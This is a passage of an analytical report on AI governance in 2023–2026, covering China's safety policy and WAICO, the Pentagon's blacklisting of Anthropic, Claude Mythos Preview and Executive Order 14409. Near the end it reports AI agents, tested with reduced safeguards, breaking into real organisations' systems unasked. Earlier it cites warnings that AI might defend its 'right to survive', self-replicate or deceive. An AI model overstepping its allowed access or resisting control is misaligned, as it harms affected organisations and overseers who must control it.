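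| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Access to AI and misuse, with a line on human control | Diplomatic proposal |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Not specified | Party instruction |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Not specified | Signal to officials |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Access to AI and misuse | Diplomatic proposal |
| Safety frameworks 2.0 and 3.0, September 2025 and 2026 | Content control, misuse and loss of control | Guidance |

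The 2017 plan, which drew American attention for its target dates, also called for the first AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment methods to be in place by 2025. It aimed to keep AI "controllable", but its specific concerns were about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

In 2021 an advisory committee to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats this as the first significant appearance of scientists' concerns in Chinese policy. Regulators saw what they called content security as more urgent, and issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The 2023 rules require companies to assess their services, mainly to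 keep out politically sensitive material. The final rules were milder than the draft and put equal emphasis on development, because the government wanted growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns.

In 2024 TC260 gave companies more detailed instructions, which Wasil and Durgin quote. A company had to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. The same document told companies to be cautious about models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", but unlike the rule on users, this warning set no test or limit.

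Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk, discussing a new international body within the UN, and sharing AI under open-source terms. Much of the initiative was about fairness. China wanted every country to take part in governing AI and to benefit from it.

At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Party's Central Committee set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which it listed with public-safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The decision was vague enough for officials to interpret the dangers differently. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, also wanted research on whether people could control general-purpose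 models.

The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held its second study session on AI in April 2025. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It did not specify what emergency these systems were for. Because the instructions were for Chinese officials, they are better evidence of the leadership's thinking than a speech abroad.

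Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his own action plan. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that Li said countries had to weigh AI development against security risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in its *Special Edition* that the plan contained detailed safety proposals but that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

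TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework contains the clearest official language on loss of control. The committee first published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Version 2.0 added a principle on preventing loss of control and five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, according to China Daily. He said one aim was to protect humanity's long-term survival.

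TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction might exceed their foresight and control. The framework also has a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. But the committee's first principles call promoting innovation the "first priority".

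No company has to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Legislators have been slower. Their 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

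### The scientists and their Western contacts

Much of the pressure for this language came from a small group of well-connected scientists and former officials. One of them was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's only Turing Award winner, whose scientific work Xi has praised in a public letter. Yao told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that people were creating a new species far more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said.

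Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned the UN Security Council in 2023 about human extinction, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the group that wrote the 2021 norms and advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of AI principles in 2019.

Some of the warnings came from people who had worked on a different kind of *anquan* (safety or security). Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might defend their "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves.

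Yao also helped to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together. At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to agree on red lines and to immediately shut down any system that crossed one. In September 2024, the dialogues' *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* urged states to set up safety institutes and fund research on verification. The participants spoke for themselves, but several of those from China advised their government.

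Wasil and Durgin's 2024 study is the most direct comparison of such views with American ones. They searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then for other terms they found in the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials and by senior academics who advise them, and Durgin translated those with no English version. For the United States, they relied on statements by policymakers and testimony to Congress.

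Experts in both countries worried about losing control of AI and about the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom had described. Forbidden political speech counted as a safety risk only in the Chinese material. The study shows that influential people in China understand the extreme dangers, but it doesn't show what the government would give up to avoid them.

Research output is somewhat better evidence than statements, because it takes more effort. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, many of them from 11 research groups.

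### Company promises and China's safety institute

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments from an industry alliance that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides. Singer and colleagues see these as a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, which some of the seventeen had never signed. The Chinese companies that did sign in Seoul had a poor record of keeping their promises. In 2026 Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as following government rules, which they already found burdensome.

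China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed for months to become the national institute. Their backers eventually formed a network instead, which spared the government from choosing between them. The network, called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English, includes Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety".

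Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, had more than 100 staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. Fu said CnAISDA had government support, but it was unclear which ministry provided it. At its launch, the association called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The new French and Indian institutes had said less about losing control of AI.

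Some of its members do test models. The Shanghai laboratory runs OpenCompass, a system that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and Zeng's institute in Beijing has developed tests for catastrophic risks. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who contributed to the account by Graylin and colleagues, thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing often spreads work on strategic technologies across several bodies. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could legally demand a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds frontier models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

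In 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, and a major state-backed testing body added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. China was therefore building the ability to test for loss of control before giving anyone the authority to act on the results, much as the United States had done with its institute.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

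Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

Under the agreement, which the international law professor Magliveras (2026) analysed article by article, WAICO is to widen access to AI, match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, align rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development and deal jointly with risks. The agreement covers only civilian AI. Members will pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and the organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves.

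The council will decide by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 29 founders join, 20 must attend, and as few as 14 votes could pass a decision. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20. The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it, so WAICO could start work with just three members. Its stated functions do not give it inspectors or the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

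WAICO's appeal to developing countries has more to do with access to AI than with safety. Xi promised them 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers matched what governments had asked for in submissions to the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva two weeks earlier. Graylin and colleagues report that governments put building capacity first in those submissions, while most non-government groups ranked safety first.

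China also had a product to offer. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Chatham House describes as close to the best American ones and much cheaper to use. A government that downloads such a model can run it on its own computers and adapt it to local languages, and no foreign supplier can later switch it off.

Enthusiasm for China's leadership is limited. Two months before the signing, Basu wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively but had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. The 29 signatures weaken that claim, although signing committed governments to little. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual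 countries. She adds that rules and standards may spread more through Chinese models than through WAICO's documents.

American chip controls helped make this strategy attractive. Chinese developers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so leading companies still trained mostly on Nvidia hardware in other countries. A company short of chips gains from releasing its weights because customers can then supply their own computing power. The controls also gave China a complaint that other countries shared. Xi told the conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Pakistan, a founding member, warned in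 September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

Some Chinese developers go further and say that the controls make AI less safe, because companies with few chips skimp on testing. These developers would benefit from looser controls, and a company with more chips could just as easily use them to train a larger model as to do more testing.

Open weights are the weakest point in China's claim to lead on safety. Fu argued in 2025 that open models are safer than closed ones because more people can find their faults, though she accepted that they may be easier to misuse. Her argument holds for ordinary bugs, which developers can fix in the next version, but not for dangerous abilities in a model people have already downloaded. Blablová notes that researchers have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than Western ones.

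In July 2026, newspapers reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Arcesati found it unclear that month whether officials were more worried about dangerous models or about losing valuable know-how. New AI export controls followed by late October, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

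### Whether the concern is real

Many Western analysts think China's talk of safety mainly serves its diplomacy. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can secure its technological lead and keep its companies competitive abroad. This view explains why CnAISDA was aimed at foreign audiences, why China announced its biggest proposals just before the Bletchley summit and just after Trump's AI action plan, and why Beijing became more vocal about safety as Washington lost interest.

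The idea that China talks about AI safety to impress foreigners explains the earlier and more domestic evidence less well. Fang's warning and the 2021 norms predate the first AI safety summit. Xi spoke of loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in January 2026, six months before he applied the phrase to AI in Shanghai. Arcesati says the Shanghai speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The Foreign Ministry's English summary has only the softer wording that AI should be "always under human control", which is odd if the phrase was meant to impress foreigners. The TC260 framework is more ambiguous evidence because the committee publishes it in Chinese and English together.

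Little of China's AI safety policy is binding, which those who think the concern is real have to explain. Chinese regulators are willing to burden companies over things the regulators fear. They made companies cut off users after a few forbidden requests, but set no comparable rule for a model that can copy itself. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

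One explanation is that officials believe in the danger but expect it to come later. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. The White House reasoned in nearly the same way in 2016, and few people accused it of insincerity. Lu thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and paid more attention as those models neared the frontier. That fits both readings, since a country with stronger models has more to fear from them and more need to look responsible.

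Singer and colleagues think that the scientists behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried, and that the government backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The arrangement gave the scientists a platform and provided the leadership with representatives whom foreigners respected. These separate motives explain more of the evidence than a single Chinese motive would, especially as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists at least seven ministries and agencies, as well as the army, with a part in frontier AI.

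The experts who attended the 2026 conference disagreed about what this means for negotiators. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to fail, and thought that joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI was more likely to succeed. Triolo saw official thinking begin to change, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin also argued that sceptics were right about China's motives but wrong to conclude that talks were useless. He cited the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries.

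In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and the biological risks of AI. In October, Concordia AI covered draft AI laws written by Chinese experts. If legislators required companies by law to test frontier models for these dangers before release, the sceptics would lose their best argument.

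## How a model that finds software flaws changed US policy, January to June 2026

At the start of 2026 the Trump administration wanted as few rules for AI companies as possible. By June it had tried to expel Anthropic from government work because the company would not drop two safety limits. It had also asked AI companies, including Anthropic, to let security officials examine their strongest models before release. Officials made that request after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public.

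### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic had been a keen supplier to the American military. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), neither side disputes that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, or that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

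Anthropic's terms for the military had always banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

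Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also worried that the American government itself might misuse AI for surveillance. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. Because some of what he objected to was legal, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes could not satisfy him.

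Hegseth held that an elected government, not its suppliers, decides how the armed forces fight. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. Biden had used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make companies report their safety tests.

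Hegseth overstated the veto, because the limits were only a term in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. But his worry had some basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander could not reasonably depend on such a call during an operation.

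Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied that label to an American company. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here".

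This dispute was about whether a company could limit what its own government did with a model, whereas earlier American arguments about AI safety had mostly concerned what companies, criminals or foreign powers might do. No law required the safety limits in Anthropic's terms of use, and the government treated them as an attack on its authority. Hegseth made what the Copenhagen School calls a securitising move by presenting the safety limits as a threat, and he took exceptional measures before any court had examined them.

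### The conflicting court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
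| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond, though she added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She started from Section 3252, in which Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's four-page justification said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but the Pentagon's lawyers backed away from this once it was clear that the company had no access to deployed models. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic, largely because of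 its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon much more deference. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", as Axios'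 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

Katsas's best point at that hearing was that the Pentagon would need a new model within three months, and that it would be totally different from the current one. This partly answers Lin's finding about access, because a company that cannot access a deployed model still trains its replacement, and nobody can fully check what it has trained the replacement to do. Bostrom made a similar argument about tests in 2014. Katsas's argument gives the Pentagon a reason to test every company's models hard, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should exclude only Anthropic.

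Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws, as the government's lawyers argued, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Washington ruling left the other designation in force, so the Pentagon could still keep Anthropic out of military contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

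By late 2026, other developers had learned that keeping a safety limit against the wishes of the American military could be very expensive. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting personally, still filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of retired senior military officers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

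Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day before the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. The model could search large bodies of software for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in code that an intruder can use to steal data or take over a machine. A model that is very good at this helps both software makers, who want to fix the mistakes, and attackers, who want to exploit them, so who gets to use it first matters most.

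Anthropic therefore limited Mythos to organisations that make or run widely used software. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its partners in Project Glasswing. The company warned that Mythos might power cyber attacks unless software makers had a chance to test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

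Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, or over 200 a day. The partners could no longer verify, disclose and repair flaws as fast as Mythos found them. Anyone else who discovers a flaw can use it until it is repaired, so the head start helped only if flaws were repaired before others found them.

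The head start was also short. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to a wider group of trusted users than Anthropic had given Mythos. One careful company could delay the danger by a few months at most, which is a good argument for a government to get involved.

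Mythos alarmed officials who had paid little attention to other warnings about AI. A tool for breaking into banks and power companies was a familiar kind of threat, and officials could want to act on it without believing in superintelligence or that an AI system might resist its owners. Even in his Paris speech, Vance had promised to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries.

The government's treatment of Anthropic became hard to understand. The company had briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving it to outsiders, and on 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk six weeks earlier. Lin remarked that the government had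 offered no evidence to explain the discrepancy.

The White House also blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cites. He described this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model, and noted that officials did not apply the same scrutiny to GPT-5.5. The administration had rejected licensing in principle, yet it was now deciding, without any published rule, who could use a commercial product.

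### The plan to test new models

Vance held a call with the heads of AI companies, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led much of the response. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on 5 May that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

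Several agencies thought CAISI was the wrong body for the job. Kahn notes that its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of cyber attacks. The intelligence agencies wanted the work, which the Commerce Department wanted to keep. Trump's advisers also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

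The officials eventually settled on a voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government their most capable models up to 90 days early, and security agencies would test them for dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft order put off deciding what to do if the tests showed a model was dangerous.

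Some of Trump's own supporters wanted more. Steve Bannon and over 60 others signed a letter that week urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Bannon's letter also shows support for them on the right.

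Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already on their way (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead.

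David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called Trump to object. He had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. On the call, he argued that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice, that it would slow American companies down, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk said he talked to Trump only after the decision and did not know what was in the order. The accounts agree most about Sacks, so he probably had the most influence.

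Another possible explanation for the delay was Trump's vanity. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that the chief executives of some leading companies could not attend and were sending deputies. But Trump later privately signed a version with a shorter testing period, which suggests that the objections to the text mattered more.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that 90 days is a long time in a fast race, and that CAISI might not have the staff to examine every model, since companies had recently released six in three months. But they argued that if the order were cancelled, officials would still get access through private arrangements, on terms they set case by case, and would have to improvise rules after a serious attack. The White House's block on wider access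 to Mythos was already one such arrangement.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after he had refused to. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable differences. The signed order added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult and shortened a 90-day period to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

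Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computers. Agencies had 30 days to begin strengthening military and civilian systems. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would find software flaws, check them and decide which to repair first. The clearinghouse was a direct response to the backlog Mythos had created. The attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

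Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to design a testing scheme together. The Commerce Department, which had run the government's model tests until then, was only to advise. The order does not mention CAISI. It allows developers to give "the Federal Government" access to a model but does not specify which agency will examine it.

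The scheme applies to a "covered frontier model", which the order does not define. Instead, the three departments were to build a classified set of tests of cyber ability, and the director of the NSA would decide how well a model must do to count as covered. Because the tests are secret, developers cannot train models to pass them, and foreign governments cannot learn from them what American officials fear most. However, nobody outside the government can check whether officials set a sensible threshold or apply it fairly. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

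| | Biden's order, 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Must report training plans and safety tests | May give the government access | May give the government access |
| Which models | Over 10^26 operations in training, as an interim rule | Those that reach a secret level of cyber ability | The same |
| Dangers in view | Weapons, cyber attacks and evasion of human control | Cyber attacks | Cyber attacks |
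| Longest testing period | None set | 90 days | 30 days |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Measuring a model's abilities directly avoids the main weakness of a computing threshold. But companies could check for themselves whether a model met Biden's threshold, whereas under Trump's order they have to ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered, and they can choose not to ask.

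Under the order, the government may have a model for at most 30 days before the developer passes it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the developer and the government choose together to receive a model early. Public release comes after that. The May draft had the same sequence with 90 days. News reports differed on when the 30 days fall. Fortune (2026) placed them before public release, writing that the government could vet models for up to a month.

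The difference affects how much the order could slow a company down. The wait before the partners get the model can last at most thirty days. The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long the partners then have exclusive access, so the public might wait much longer than a month. The order also doesn't explain how to count the days if a developer skips the partners and releases a model to everyone at once.

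Finally, the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks had feared licensing even though the May draft included the same sentence. Companies could ignore the whole scheme without breaking a rule or facing a penalty, so by the standard in the first section, the order was binding on federal agencies but not on AI companies.

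The policy's main effect was to move responsibility for model testing from a standards laboratory mainly to security agencies, with the NSA deciding which models mattered. The Copenhagen School's theory predicts such a move when officials come to see an issue as a threat. Kingdon's account better explains the policy's contents. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had already proposed a period for the government to "kick the tires" of new models, and Mythos gave officials a reason to take up the idea. Scientific American's description of the policy as a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach is too strong, since CAISI was already testing models by agreement and the Action Plan had asked for such tests in 2025.

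Three days later Trump signed a separate memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. It told agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff and to ensure that AI systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After the quarrel with Anthropic, officials could take "controllable" to mean that suppliers must impose no limits as easily as that the systems themselves must obey.

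### Too weak or too strong

Critics who found the order weak pointed out that it depends on developers' goodwill. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the NSA defined covered models narrowly, or if 30 days were too short to find the dangers. It also noted that the order came with no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The final text, like the draft, does not address what happens when a test goes badly. If officials find that a model can break into power stations, they can tell the developer but must rely on it to act.

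The order also covers only models that are very good at cyber attacks. It would not cover a model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or deceived its testers. Biden's order had named all three dangers. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning alignment with human values, to computer security.

Those who feared the order thought its voluntary scheme would become mandatory. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The fear of mandatory rules has some precedent, since AI companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and within about a year and a half the European Union and California had both written versions of that promise into law. The order's disclaimer would not prevent a repeat,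 because Congress can pass a law and a later president can replace the order. People who think the tests are useful will see the chance of mandatory tests as a point in the order's favour.

The best objection to the order is that it could lead to favouritism. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out that officials would help decide which companies got early access to models such as Mythos. A bank that can scan its software a month before its rivals is safer than they are, and officials could make early access depend on political loyalty. Since the tests are secret, a company that lost out might never learn why. The worry is more plausible for this government than for some others, because a federal judge was about to rule that it had punished an AI company for criticising it. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute still called the order "imperfect"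 but "a step in the right direction".

The claim that testing would make America lose its lead over China is less convincing. Anthropic had by then voluntarily kept Mythos from the public for eight weeks, almost twice the new maximum for government testing, and it was still one of the leading developers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, announced that about 150 more organisations would get the model, after several weeks of work with partners and the government. A month's delay could matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but officials would then have far more reason to examine a model first.

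### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The administration soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. In June Anthropic withdrew another model, Claude Fable 5, after the Commerce Department sent it a letter under the export rules. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the government had made the company suspend a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. It suggested that Congress compare this approach with the order's voluntary one and consider how forced suspensions might affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

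This did not contradict the order's disclaimer, which covers only the testing scheme in section 3. Another section preserves every department's existing legal powers, and export controls are among the strongest of these. Officials had used them mainly on chips. In 2025 the Trump administration had dropped Biden's plan to apply them to model weights, but a year later it wanted something similar for a single model.

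Sacks had worried that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. The Commerce Department showed that the government could take a model out of use without any testing scheme. A company in Anthropic's position had no published threshold to check beforehand, and it knew less about what officials would accept than it would have under a licensing law. On 9 July Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

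Allied governments also had reasons to be uneasy about how Washington was handling new models. According to Axios, even before Trump cancelled the May signing, people in the industry were asking whether a company that gave a model to American officials early would still be free to share it with allies that wanted to run their own tests. Britain had the most to lose, because its AI Security Institute depended on early access to American models. A foreign bank or ministry that builds its work on an American model also has to consider that an official in Washington may one day have that model suspended. The open-weight models that Chinese companies offer avoid this risk, because no supplier can suspend them.

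## Agents that broke out of tests and the response of regulators, July to December 2026

In the spring of 2026, American officials worried about people who might use AI to break into computers. That summer, during tests of their hacking skills, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. The White House responded with a voluntary accord, and regulators in Washington and Brussels began inquiries under existing laws.

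### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of 898 hacking exercises to measure how dangerous its models were. It had reduced the models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities, and it intended to keep them off the internet. The incident that followed involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage.

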